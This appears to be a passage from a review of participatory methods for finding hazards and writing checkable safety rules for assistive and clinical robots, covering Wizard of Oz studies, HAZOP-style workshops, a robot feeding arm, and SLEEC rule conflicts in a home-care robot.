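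The method can bring out warning signs that people would not think of if asked a general question. But people forget details, and knowing how the event ended can change what they think they noticed. They may also leave out an embarrassing mistake. Someone who was unconscious can't describe what happened, so it helps to interview a witness too. If the machine is new, there may be no near misses to ask about.

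### Mock-ups and acted scenes

A mock-up gives people something specific to react to, and even a document can do this. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians and eight AI experts what clinicians need to know about an AI tool. At first, participants wanted to know where the training data came from. When the clinicians saw a completed reporting checklist, they picked out a more specific item, class imbalance, which means some kinds of case are much more common in the data than others. They found the checklist's explanation of it too technical.

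People can act out how a robot would be used, a technique known as bodystorming. The team builds a full-size model from cheap materials and asks one person to play the robot. Another person goes through an ordinary task, such as getting out of a chair. The team then repeats the scene with something going wrong, such as the person dropping a walking stick or a grandchild running in. After each run, everyone says when they wanted the robot to stop.

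*The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults* (2025) describes workshops on wearable robots in which older adults tried a demonstration device, had time to reflect between sessions, and acted out several uses. When they acted out a massage, they realised that the robot would have to adapt to different parts of the body, and discussed attachments made for individual users. *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026) gives examples of what teams miss if they do not adapt a robot to the place where it will work. In an earlier project in a care setting, the screen was too small and the voice too quiet for people with impaired sight or hearing.

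However, a cardboard mock-up is light and does not move suddenly, and participants know that nobody will get hurt. They can learn where a robot arm would block the way to the door, but not whether the arm's speed would frighten them.

### Wizard of Oz studies

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls all or part of a machine while the participant believes it works by itself. This lets a team test a behaviour before writing the software for it. The team first decides what the operator can see and do, so the machine does not seem more capable than a real one could be. The team then records the participant using the machine for a realistic task. Afterwards, the participant describes any moments of surprise or worry.

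Fischer-Janzen and colleagues used this method to study a robot arm that people would control with their eyes. The user looks at an object, such as a cup, and the robot carries out the task associated with it. But people also look at things they don't want. A common solution is to select an object only after the user has looked at it for a set time, called the dwell time. If the dwell time is too short, a passing glance can set the arm moving, and if it is too long, the arm doesn't respond to real choices.

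The first of the researchers' two studies was an online survey with a video of the robot. They analysed responses from 14 people with severe motor disabilities, nine relatives or friends, and 11 medical professionals. Seventeen respondents thought that they, or the person they cared for, could use the system, three disagreed, and 14 did not answer. Nobody asked whether a stray glance could trigger the wrong action.

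In the second study, 24 people without motor impairments sat in front of the real arm wearing eye-tracking glasses. The experimenter sat behind them, watched their gaze on a screen and started the matching movement. These participants did raise safety concerns. One feared setting off the wrong action by looking at the wrong object, and others were unsure whether the robot would stop if they looked away. People with robotics experience pointed out that the emergency stop was too far from the user and that the gripper, which had no pressure sensors, could crush a hand. Some participants felt safer once they knew that the arm would not reach beyond the edge of the table, a limit that could be written as a constraint.

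The two groups consisted of different people, about half of the second group had worked with robots, and, as the researchers acknowledge, the survey had no question about safety. The results therefore do not establish that people notice dangers only when they meet the real machine. A fairer test would show the video and the real arm to people from the same group and ask them the same questions.

In the second study, about 70% of selections would have succeeded with a dwell time of half a second, but only 38% of looks at the piece of food closest to the user lasted that long. Participants turned their heads to look sideways but not to look down, and the glasses were less accurate at the edge of their view. Some of the intended users cannot move their heads at all, so a dwell time chosen from these data might not suit them.

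The hidden operator also made the robot seem more reliable than it would be on its own. The experimenter knew the order in which each participant would do the tasks, and could therefore guess what an unclear glance meant. So participants had little chance to see the robot choose the wrong object, though this was one of the hazards that worried them. A team could have the operator make planned mistakes, as long as the participant is out of the arm's reach.

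### Days in a home or ward

In situated participatory design, people use a working prototype for days in the place where it will operate, and help to change it. The team installs a simple version and agrees on how anyone can stop it. Users and staff note what bothers them, perhaps by pressing a button that saves the last minute of data. Each evening or week, the team and the users decide what to change, then try the new version. This can show how a robot fits in with mealtimes, visitors and tiredness, which a one-hour session cannot reproduce.

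The hospital pilot of the children's therapy robot by Dyck and colleagues worked partly in this way. Some children turned out to be too small for the exercise bike used at the start of the programme, so the team developed an alternative warm-up. The robot was also supposed to ask the children whether they had understood an exercise, but it could not recognise their answers accurately enough, so the therapist entered them by hand. This kept the sessions going, but the pilot therefore could not show what would happen if a child said no and no adult was there to hear it.

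Such studies are expensive, so they usually include few people. The team also has to rule out the worst hazards beforehand, because nobody should live for a week with a prototype that could injure them.

### Settings that do not yet exist

Speculative design uses stories, drawings or films to let people judge a machine nobody has built. *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) describes workshops on robots that could help frail people. The researchers invented a robot for each need, feasible or not, and explained how it would work. Participants said what they liked and disliked, then discussed the robot's appearance, control, performance, practicalities and any concerns.

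Showing people how a machine can fail helps draw out constraints. Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts*, showed nine one-minute videos to ten people who cannot eat without help. The videos paired the robot's intended behavior with a mistake. In one pair, the robot offered food when the user opened their mouth, and then when the user yawned. In another, it responded when the user said "food please", and then when someone else at the table said it.

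The videos let people consider mistakes without being exposed to them. But participants mostly discuss the failures the researchers imagined, so the team should also ask them to invent others. People may also be wrong about how they would react; for example, someone who laughs at the yawning video might be frightened by a real fork.

### An illustration: the alarm a nurse ignores

In this invented example, a hospital wants a program that decides which bedside alarms to send to nurses' phones. A researcher on the ward notices that one nurse routinely ignores the low-oxygen alarm at a certain bed, but one time hurries over.

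If a researcher asks a nurse why she ignores an alarm, she may say only that it goes off all the time. The researcher learns more by asking what she looked at before deciding to stay where she was, what was different the time she went, and what she would tell a new colleague. The nurse then explains that the sensor, a clip on the patient's finger, gives false readings when he moves his hand, so she glances at the pulse wave on the monitor. She waits if the wave is jagged and the patient is chatting, but goes to him if it is smooth or he seems drowsy.

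The team and the nurse write a first draft:

*The program must alert a nurse when the oxygen reading stays below the alarm limit for 15 seconds, unless the signal is poor.*

They test it on 40 past alarms, including ones that the nurse answered. They use the monitor's own recordings, since staff may enter times in the notes later. The patient was in danger in six of the 40 cases. The draft rule would have avoided 27 of the 34 unnecessary alerts, but it would also have missed one of the six dangerous cases. That patient was short of oxygen and had become restless, so his hand was moving and the signal was poor. When the researcher shows her the case, the nurse says that she would have gone, because he had been calm an hour earlier. She had not mentioned this before. The team changes the rule:

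*The program must alert a nurse when the oxygen reading stays below the alarm limit for 15 seconds. If the signal is poor, it may wait up to 30 seconds longer, but it must then send the alert unless the reading has recovered.*

The new rule sends an alert in all six dangerous cases, though one alert comes 30 seconds later. It avoids only 19 of the unnecessary alerts. Doctors and other nurses still have to decide whether the delay is acceptable and whether the alarm limit itself is right. Six cases are far too few to show that the rule is safe, and the team has adjusted the rule to fit them. The team therefore needs to test it on new cases, preferably from other wards.

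The nurse's habit might also be a bad one if she ignores the alarm because she has too many patients and has only been lucky so far. Asking what she looks at helps to tell whether the habit is sound, because someone who is only tired of the noise will struggle to name anything.

### Whose knowledge is it?

A critic could object that the researcher, not the nurse, wrote the rule about the jagged wave. Researchers choose what to observe, which remarks to follow up and what words to use, so the rule may express their own ideas while appearing to have the nurse's authority. The objection is serious because a researcher who misunderstands a remark without noticing will record the mistake as fact.

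The usual reply is that researchers should check their drafts with the participants, a step called a member check. Mingels and colleagues decided against one to avoid influencing participants' views in possible follow-up research. Participants could read their own transcripts, but a transcript does not show how the researchers interpreted it. Skipping the member check is defensible in a study of general preferences. But if the study leads to a rule that could keep an alarm silent, misunderstanding participants matters much more than influencing their opinions.

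A community researcher who is paralysed from the neck down helped Nanavati and colleagues interpret what participants said. He joined five of the ten meetings at which the team decided how to classify participants' remarks, and he also helped design the videos and led the interviews. Involving him in the interpretation is a stronger safeguard than asking for approval at the end, but most of the participants came from his own contacts, so he and they may have shared some blind spots.

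A member check can also fail, because people may approve a sentence that sounds reasonable or approve it to avoid being rude. The nurse who denied using workarounds might have approved a summary that mentioned none. Showing participants what a rule would do in cases they remember is probably better. In the alarm example, the nurse had no complaint about the first draft until she saw the patient it would have missed.

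### What to leave under the user's control

Even after all this, the nurse may sometimes go to a bed because the patient "doesn't look right" and be unable to say more. Collins thinks relational knowledge and bodily skill can in principle be spelled out, but collective knowledge cannot, as far as anyone can foresee. He argues that a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. If he is right, a robot may one day detect a loss of balance as well as a physiotherapist does, but deciding whether to push a frightened patient to take one more step would be harder to automate.

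The team could also train a model on thousands of the nurse's decisions, so that nobody has to put her skill into words. This could produce a useful alarm, but it would not produce a safety constraint, so the team would still need to write a separate limit on what the model may do.

When people have good judgement that no one can write down, it is sensible to let them act on it directly. Early participatory designers similarly wanted computers to be tools under the control of skilled workers, as Elmqvist and colleagues explain. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a robot that talks with people who have dementia. Carers knew about residents' past traumas, daily routines and changing mental state, and this knowledge helped determine when the robot should start, pause or change the subject. A team could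 turn some of it into rules, such as a list of topics to avoid with a certain resident. For the rest, it would be enough to require the robot to fall silent when a carer presses pause and stay silent until the carer restarts it.

Direct control works only if someone is able and willing to use it. The people who fell in Cambridge had alarm buttons but mostly did not press them, and an emergency stop does not help a person who cannot reach it. So the talking robot also needs a rule for when no carer is in the room, such as ending the conversation and calling a carer if the resident becomes distressed.

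## Analysing hazards together with users and clinicians

Requiring a robot to call a carer when a resident becomes distressed addresses one danger that somebody happened to think of. In a joint hazard analysis, users and clinicians work with engineers to search more systematically for other dangers.

### Running a session

Before the session, a facilitator describes the task in plain language. Menon, Holthaus and colleagues (2024) argue that it is unfair to make people learn technical vocabulary just to voice an ethical concern, and the same is true of safety concerns. For the home robot that finds its user on the floor, the description could have five steps: the robot notices the person, asks whether to call for help, waits for an answer, calls or does not call, and says what it has done. The group then works through five stages:

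1. Participants walk through the task, preferably acting it out, and correct the description. A carer might point out that most falls happen in the bathroom, where the robot does not go.
2. The facilitator prompts each step with guide words such as "never", "early" or "opposite" and asks what would happen. If the step is a command, the facilitator can instead ask about the four ways in which a command can be unsafe.
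3. Participants rate how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is.
4. The group turns each serious hazard into a draft constraint.
5. Someone takes responsibility for checking each constraint, with a test and a deadline.

This invented example shows what a group might write about the step in which the robot waits for an answer.

| Prompt | What a participant says | Severity and likelihood | Draft constraint | Who checks it |
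|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never: no answer comes | User: "I take my hearing aids out at night." | High; likely at night | If nobody answers within 60 seconds, the robot must call for help. | An engineer, with users who have taken out their hearing aids |
| Early: the robot asks at once | User: "I'd say no just to get my breath back." | Medium; likely | If the person refuses but is still on the floor five minutes later, the robot must ask again. | The user and carer, in an acted fall |
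| Opposite: the robot hears "no" when the user said "yes" | Carer: "The television is always on." | High; occasional | The robot must repeat a refusal aloud and act on it only if the user confirms it. | An engineer, with the television on |

Lay participants add most in the first two stages, because an engineer might not think of the hearing aids or the television. Lay participants are also the best judges of how bad an outcome would be for them. Engineers have to lead once the group starts writing constraints, because they know what the sensors can detect and can see when two constraints conflict. For example, someone without their hearing aids might refuse an ambulance, fail to hear the robot repeat their answer, and be sent one anyway. Engineers also have to raise the failures that users cannot see, such as a sensor that keeps sending an old reading.

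People without engineering training can work with guide words. In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) turned the words into questions about expectations, such as what would happen if a robot did something earlier than its user expected. They tried these questions with 13 schoolgirls aged 13 to 17 and with five university researchers. The groups discussed a robot that reminds people to take medicine, suggests exercises, and offers a video call if the user seems lonely. One hazard that emerged was that users might believe the robot was monitoring them when it was not. This is physically dangerous because someone who falls might wait for help that nobody has called. Neither group consisted of people who need such a robot, so the workshops do not show that the intended users would find the hazards that matter most to them.

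A trained analyst can also do the repetitive work alone. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes three robot projects in which analysts modelled the task and worked through the guide words, and robotics and domain experts then discussed the results. For a robot that helps people stand up and walk, hospital doctors also checked the task model. This approach saves the doctors many hours, but commenting on the hazards in a finished list is easier than noticing one that is missing.

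Taking part in the whole analysis can also change how staff see their work. In *Analyzing and mitigating the risks of patient harm*, front-line staff analysed how patients move from the operating room to intensive care. They said the results "opened their eyes" and helped them think about the whole process instead of only their own part.

### Why multiplied scores mislead

Many hospitals rank hazards with a single number. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026), staff in a hospital department for children and adolescents, supported by a team leader, tried out the usual method. It scores each failure on how often it occurs, how severe it is, and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number.

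Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why multiplying the scores is unsound. The scores, usually from 1 to 10, are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying them can make very different failures look the same. A mild, frequent failure with severity 3, probability 8 and detectability 8 has a risk priority number of 192, and so does a severe, rarer failure with severity 8, probability 3 and detectability 8. If the group then changes its mind slightly and raises each severity by one point, the mild failure's number rises by 64 to 256, but the severe failure's rises by only 24 to 216.

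Keeping severity and likelihood separate is safer. The group can then decide that any failure that could kill someone needs a constraint, even if it is rare. Users should have a strong say in severity. For likelihood, the group should also look at incident records and test results, because few people have seen enough failures to estimate how often they happen.

### A feeding robot designed with two of its users

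One of the best-documented examples of joint hazard analysis is a robot arm from the University of Washington that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team developed it with two community researchers, Tyler Schrenk and Jonathan Ko, who both had quadriplegia from spinal cord injuries and co-authored the paper. Schrenk took part in early tests and became a community researcher in 2021. The team planned to hold the first multi-day trial in his home, but he died in 2023, a few months before it. His friend Ko continued the work.

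The user taps a piece of food in a camera image on a phone or other device. The robot spears the food with a fork and waits. When the user tells it to continue, it finds the user's face and moves the fork in a straight line towards the mouth. Schrenk and colleagues listed 15 off-nominal scenarios, in which the user, the robot or the surroundings depart from the plan.

| User | Robot | Surroundings |
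|---|---|---|
| No longer wants the bite | Hits an object | Food falls off the fork |
| Gets drawn into a conversation | Fails to see the food | User, robot and plate are in unexpected positions |
| Cannot eat, for example because of coughing | Fails to pick up the food | The local network fails |
| Takes only part of the bite | Fails to see the face | The phone or other device fails |
| Presses the wrong button | Stops too far from the face | Voice control fails, for example because of noise |

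Schrenk noticed that users could resolve many of these situations themselves if they had enough control. The team therefore let users pause the arm, send it back, retry a movement or redirect the robot at any time. Users can also steer the arm directly and adjust its speed near the mouth and how far away it stops. The researchers designed the pause and back controls by asking a community researcher how he wanted them to work and drawing them in a picture editor while he talked.

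The robot also has fixed limits on the force on its fork. As the fork approaches the face, the robot aborts the movement if the force exceeds 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. The limit is 4 newtons for most other movements, and much higher for spearing food. A separate watchdog program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and the emergency stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. The robot stops if it goes half a second without an "all clear" from the watchdog, so it also stops if the watchdog crashes.

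### What happened at the meals

In the first study, Ko and five other people with motor impairments each ate a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. The robot picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts (75%), with success rates for individual users ranging from 65% to 88%. Users in earlier research had considered about 80% good enough. The robot brought 94% of one participant's bites to where he could eat them, and all of everyone else's. The median time per bite ranged from one minute to almost two and a half, while people without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds. Ko and four of the other five said they had been confident they would remain safe. Usability ratings ranged from F to A+.

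The researchers counted 71 problems other than missed bites, and users resolved 47 of them (66%) without help. One man raised the overall rate by resolving 22 of those 47, most of which were windows that popped up on his phone. Excluding his meal, users resolved 25 of 46 problems (54%). The first participant resolved eight of nine and the second only two of 12, though the paper's text swaps the percentages for these two people.

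In the second study, Ko used the robot at home for five days and fed himself all ten planned meals. Without his help, the robot delivered at least 80% of the bites in six meals and picked up at least 80% in five. Ko did more of the steering in the others. When poor lighting made face detection unreliable, he did not want the arm to approach on its own, because it might come near his eyes. Steering it by hand took many commands, so he found a starting position from which one button press would bring the fork to his mouth. An occupational therapist judged that the robot had reduced his need for help at meals from complete dependence to supervision.

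Nanavati and colleagues draw three lessons from the studies. Users must be able to adjust the robot because homes vary so much. Things will go wrong, but users can overcome these problems if they have several ways to control the robot. The robot's usefulness also depends on the situation. Ko could eat with it while watching television but not while working, because it needed too much of his attention. He also did not want to control everything. When the researchers showed him how the robot represents nearby obstacles and discussed ways for him to adjust this, he told them to automate it completely.

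These results do not show that the robot is safe for someone eating alone, because researchers attended every meal and one of them monitored the software. The robot has fed people for a little over 15 hours in total. If a dangerous fault occurred on average once in 100 hours, the chance of seeing it in 15 hours would be only about 14%.

### Fixed limits and ways to recover

For almost every hazard, designers can either set a fixed limit, such as the feeding robot's 1-newton cut-off, or give the user a way to recover, such as a button that sends the fork back. Fixed limits can work even if the user is distracted or unable to move, and engineers can test them before anyone uses the robot. Recovery controls can deal with situations nobody foresaw, and they leave the user in charge of the meal.

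Fixed limits also caused problems during the meals. After the arm made two extremely large movements, the team set it to reject any plan in which its joints would turn too far. At the next participant's meal, the only plan the robot could find in time exceeded this limit, so the arm was stuck until a researcher raised the limit and restarted the software. The limit also blocked some movements in Ko's home, but by then he could steer the arm past the problem himself. At another meal, the fork was left pressing on the plate with a force above the force limit, so every further movement failed until researchers lifted the arm.

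Recovery controls also failed. The first participant used voice control, and his phone mistook a number he mentioned in conversation for a command. Both men's usual controls were least available while they were eating. The first participant couldn't give commands while chewing. Ko uses a mouth joystick and sucks on a straw to click, which could make him choke if he had food in his mouth. The first participant also once pressed "back" by mistake. The arm withdrew from his face, but an automatic setting immediately returned it. The team fixed this error before the next meal.

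An emergency stop also depends on a person to press it and on hardware to register the press. When the arm made its first of two extremely large movements, a researcher pressed the button and nothing happened, so another researcher had to shut down the control software. At the next meal, Ko pressed the button during the second large movement and the arm stopped immediately. The team replaced the button's worn adapter only after that meal. If the button still appeared to be connected, the watchdog could not have caught the first failure, because an unregistered press looks the same as no press.

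A fixed limit is better when harm would be quick or irreversible, or when the user might not notice the danger or be able to react. A fork pressing against someone's face meets all of these conditions. Recovery is better when the user has time to decide and the right response depends on what they want, as when the robot offers a piece of food they no longer want. Many hazards need both. If the fork touches something unexpected, the force limit can stop the arm, and the user can then decide whether to retry or send the arm back. The team must also decide who may change a limit. The feeding robot's settings menu lets users change the arm's speed near the mouth, but not the force limit.

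### A robot that supports patients during mammography

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a prototype robot with two arms that hold patients in position during a mammogram if they have little upper-body strength. Staff cannot hold them during the X-ray because of the radiation. Patients may not be able to push a button or lean away during the procedure, so the designers relied more on fixed limits.

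Patients' representatives took part in only some of the work. A radiographer on the team helped to map the usual procedure, and roboticists explained what the machine could do. Representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity, described the physical and psychological difficulties patients might face. Their advice influenced how the robot positions patients and led to comfort checks. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts then applied guide words to the procedure to identify what could go wrong. The paper does not list the charity's representatives among the participants in this stage.

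The team asked what would follow if each step did not happen, happened without a reason, came early or late, or used a wrong value. They then listed unsafe actions by radiographers and patients separately. For example, a radiographer might take the X-ray before the patient's posture was steady, or a patient might move before the arms had returned to a safe position. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or misunderstandings, even though every part of the robot was working.

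The analysis led the team to tighten all 19 of the original requirements and add eight new ones. Three kinds of constraint were especially important:

- Gating prevents a step from starting until certain conditions hold. The X-ray stays locked until the patient's posture is steady, the arms are still, the patient has agreed, and the radiographer has confirmed.
- A stabilisation period makes the system wait after the patient's posture changes or something interrupts the procedure.
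- Revalidation makes the system check the patient's posture, the arms' planned path and the patient's readiness again after an interruption, a fault or an unexpected movement.

These constraints do not depend on the radiographer remembering every check. But the requirements do not specify the length of the stabilisation period, so nobody could yet tell whether the robot had breached that constraint. A longer wait makes a blurred image less likely but keeps the patient in a tiring position. People with spinal injuries could help choose the length, since they know how long they can stay in such a position.

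Another new requirement is that the arms relax into a "low-force, low-rigidity" posture after a fault. This protects a patient from arms that press too hard, but someone who cannot sit upright without support might slump when the arms relax. The charity's representatives might have raised this danger if they had taken part in the guide-word sessions.

The severity ratings would also benefit from patients' views. They include three levels of safety hazard but only one level, "annoyance", for non-physical harm. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that such harm can include deep distress or loss of dignity, and propose adding more levels with help from users and clinicians.

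### An analysis of computer-aided diagnosis

In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) used STPA to study how doctors might misuse or misunderstand a program that suggests diagnoses. They do not report that any clinicians took part, and leave studies with clinicians for later. They identified five system-level constraints, 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to those actions, and derived six design guidelines.

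The first constraint is that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the program. This is a reasonable goal, but nobody could recognise a breach without first deciding how much reliance is too much. The constraint also makes the clinician responsible for avoiding the hazard, whereas the mammography robot's lock on the X-ray still works if the radiographer is tired or in a hurry.

The guidelines are more specific, and the researchers built a prototype interface to demonstrate them. It displays the program's confidence, reminds clinicians to think critically, and includes a summary written by a language model, which the researchers warn could itself encourage too much trust. It also shows how well different methods of explaining a diagnosis agree, and a low score is meant to make the clinician look again.

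Clinicians might have noticed that this score would trigger warnings too often. Hagiwara and colleagues tested it on 40 images of skin lesions, using two methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the diagnosis. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the highlighted areas averaged 0.13, with a variance of 0.01. The researchers count 0.4 or below as low agreement, so the great majority of the images would trigger a warning. Their example of a case that needs a second look scores 0.363, well above the average. A dermatologist would probably have asked how often the warning appears, because people soon learn to ignore a warning that appears for almost every patient.

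People who would use the feeding robot asked for ways to recover, while professionals working on the mammography robot produced mostly locks and checks. This difference seems to reflect who took part, but it may be mostly due to the different dangers the machines pose.

### What groups overlook

Even people who know a task well can leave out a common failure. Shebl and colleagues studied two hospital teams in England that had analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers invited 70 professionals, and 14 took part. They compared the teams' lists of possible failures with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

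The teams may have overlooked the missed dose because it is less dramatic than an overdose, though the study did not test this. Guide words should help with less dramatic hazards, because a group that has to ask what happens if a step does not take place will probably think of a missed dose. The facilitator can also bring incident reports, which are incomplete because staff do not report everything, but do not depend on what participants remember during the session.

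Ratings can depend on who takes part. A consultant who had not taken part reviewed the antibiotic lists, pointed out missing failures, such as not checking for allergies, and thought that some of the listed failures deserved a much higher priority. If a senior doctor speaks first, a nurse or patient may hesitate to disagree. To avoid this, participants can write down their ratings before anyone discusses them. The facilitator then reads out the highest and lowest without names and asks what each could be based on. The group should record any disagreement that remains, because an average would hide it.

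Participants also struggle to list hazards they have never experienced. Ko told the University of Washington that a heavy robot might tilt a table, and that people don't usually think about lighting when they eat. The list of 15 scenarios included the robot failing to detect the user's face, but not the robot detecting a face that is not there. This happened in Ko's home when light reflected off his forehead. Once he realised what was wrong, he asked a carer to put a cap on his head.

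## Turning agreed norms into rules that can be checked

A joint hazard analysis produces constraints in everyday language, such as "if nobody answers within 60 seconds, the robot must call for help". Two such constraints can contradict each other unnoticed, because the contradiction may appear only when two emergencies happen within minutes of each other. Software can search for these contradictions if the team first writes its constraints in a fixed form. One such form is the SLEEC rule, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it is meant to express. Researchers in York and Toronto have built most of the tools for it.

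### From principle to rule

In Calinescu and colleagues' method, a rule begins as a principle, such as respect for a person's autonomy. A robot cannot measure autonomy, so the participants choose something observable to stand in for it. For the home robot that finds its user on the floor, the stand-in is whether the user assents to a call for help. The team then links the stand-in to one of the robot's capabilities, in this case speech recognition, and writes a rule about how the robot must respond to the answer.

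A rule that can be checked is always cruder than the principle it stands in for. For example, someone may agree to a call only because the robot keeps asking, but the speech recogniser will record the same "yes" as it would from someone who wanted help.

Sometimes a rule needs a capability that the robot lacks, or a capability causes a problem, as when a camera intrudes on visitors' privacy. The team then changes the robot or the rule and tries again. If no combination works, Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling the robot as a good outcome.

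The finished rule has this form:

*When* trigger *and* condition, *then* response *within* time, *unless* defeater.

The trigger is an event, such as a smoke alarm. The condition depends on measures, which are facts the robot can look up, such as whether the user is undressed. The response is something the robot must do by a deadline, or must not do for a set time. A defeater is an exception that cancels the response or replaces it with another. The condition, the time and the defeater are optional.

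A rule can have several exceptions, or defeaters. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when it starts filming. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead of sounding a loud alarm beside them. But if the air is hotter than 35°C, there is probably a fire, so the drone may film without restriction. An "otherwise" clause can add a fallback for a missed deadline, such as flying home if a broken loudspeaker prevents the drone from sounding the alarm in time. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped develop this wording. They strongly preferred it to the "if–then–else" of ordinary programming, mainly because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

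### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues' rules for the home robot include these two, put here into plain English:

- R2: When a smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Each rule seems reasonable by itself. But suppose the user falls while cooking and refuses help, and the pan on the stove sets off the smoke alarm a minute later.

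| Minute | What happens | R2 (smoke alarm) | R3 (refused call) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls and refuses help | Does not apply yet | Forbids a call until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | Requires a call by minute 3 | Still forbids a call |
| 3 | The deadline for the fire call passes | Broken if the robot has not called | Still forbids a call |
| 4 | The ban ends | Already broken | Allows a call |

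The robot must break one of the rules. The same conflict arises whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the refusal, because R2 requires a call within two minutes of the alarm and the ban on calling lasts four minutes from the refusal. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can obey both rules by calling between minutes 4 and 5, after the ban ends. The four-minute figure comes from the paper's table of rules, although the paper's text gives the ban as three minutes.

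### The person who cannot answer

R3 has a second flaw because it is the early draft, which treats missing assent as a refusal even when the person is unconscious. In the table by Calinescu and colleagues, the ban on calling for help ends after 4 minutes. The robot may then call, but no rule requires it to, because the defeater has replaced the duty to call, so a robot could leave an unconscious person on the floor all night and still obey R3. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot can never call help for an unresponsive person, which is stricter than what their table says.

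### What the repair changes

The researchers repair both flaws with a new version of the rule:

- R3′: When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person is responsive and does not assent, in which case do not call for 1 minute.

An unconscious person no longer meets the exception, so the robot must call. The shorter ban also deals with the smoke alarm in the example. If the alarm sounds after the refusal, the fire call is due at least 2 minutes after the refusal, and the ban has ended by then.

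However, the repair fails if the alarm sounds before the fall. Suppose the user hurries to the kitchen in response to the alarm, falls 90 seconds after it sounds, and refuses help. R2 now requires a call within 30 seconds, while R3′ forbids one for a minute. A robot that called as soon as the alarm sounded would avoid the conflict, but R2 allows it to wait two minutes.

The repair also shortens the time a refusal protects someone. Under R3, a conscious person who said "no" could count on 4 minutes without a call, but under R3′ the robot may call after 1 minute. Someone who wants to get up unaided therefore has three fewer minutes to do so, because the rule now allows for a fire that will almost never happen.

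The team could have avoided this loss by keeping the 4-minute ban and giving the smoke alarm priority over it. Calinescu and colleagues do let a smoke alarm override the ban when they describe how the robot would apply its rules. That priority removes the original conflict, so there is no technical reason to shorten the ban.

The choice between these repairs is a value judgement, so it should go back to the people who helped to set the rule. Calinescu and colleagues say that teams should resolve such problems with the relevant stakeholders, and they present the shorter ban as only one possible fix, but they do not describe asking users about it. In *Participatory AI: A Method for Integrating Inclusive and Ethical Design Considerations*, Stimson and Raper (2024) propose a stricter arrangement, in which the end users, rather than the manager responsible for a product, decide whether it meets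 its requirements. Under that arrangement, approving R3′ would require both a report of "no conflicts" and the users' acceptance of the 1-minute ban. If the users disagreed among themselves, the team would need another way to settle the matter, because a rule checker cannot do so.

### What the checkers look for

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define the possible problems in terms of histories. A history is a sequence of events and measures with their times, such as a fall at minute 0 and an alarm at minute 1. Let L(R) be the set of all histories that obey every rule in a rule set R. There are four main kinds of problem:

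- Conflict: applying a rule leads to a breach. If this happens every time, L(R) contains no history in which the rule is triggered. If it happens only in certain situations, as with R2 and R3, the conflict is called situational.
- Redundancy: removing a rule adds no new histories to L(R).
- Insufficiency: L(R) contains a history that the participants want to prevent.
- Over-restriction: L(R) contains no history in which the system does something it needs to do.

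Feng and colleagues illustrate over-restriction with another robot. One rule requires it to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, although the team wanted it to stay for at least 30.

Redundancy is usually less serious, but it makes rules harder to maintain. It can arise from a repair, as in an earlier set of rules for the home robot, the Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*. The original smoke-alarm rule allowed 5 minutes for the call. The rule writers were concerned about a delay of more than 2 minutes, so they added a rule with a 2-minute limit but kept the original. The original is now redundant, because a robot that calls within 2 minutes has also called within 5. Anyone who later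 relaxes the 2-minute rule may not realise that the 5-minute limit still applies.

A computer can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To find the other two kinds of problem, it also needs a list of what the system must prevent and what it must be able to do. People can add to this list without learning logic. For example, if a resident says "I don't want it to leave me before someone comes", the whole rule set can be checked against that requirement.

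Two tools, SLEEC-TK and LEGOS-SLEEC, do most of the checking. SLEEC-TK compares rules two at a time. It translates them into a mathematical notation for timed events, then uses a program called a model checker to explore the possible sequences of events. LEGOS-SLEEC checks all the rules together by translating them into logic and searching for a sequence of events that fits them. If none exists, it uses the proof of this to identify the clauses responsible.

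Rules should be checked as a whole set because some conflicts appear only when three rules are combined. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) describes a pattern of this kind that could occur in a hospital. For example, one rule might require a scan within 5 hours of admission, another might require a drug within 5 hours of the scan, and a third might forbid the drug for 10 hours after admission. The hospital could follow any two of these rules for every patient it admits, but it could not follow all three.

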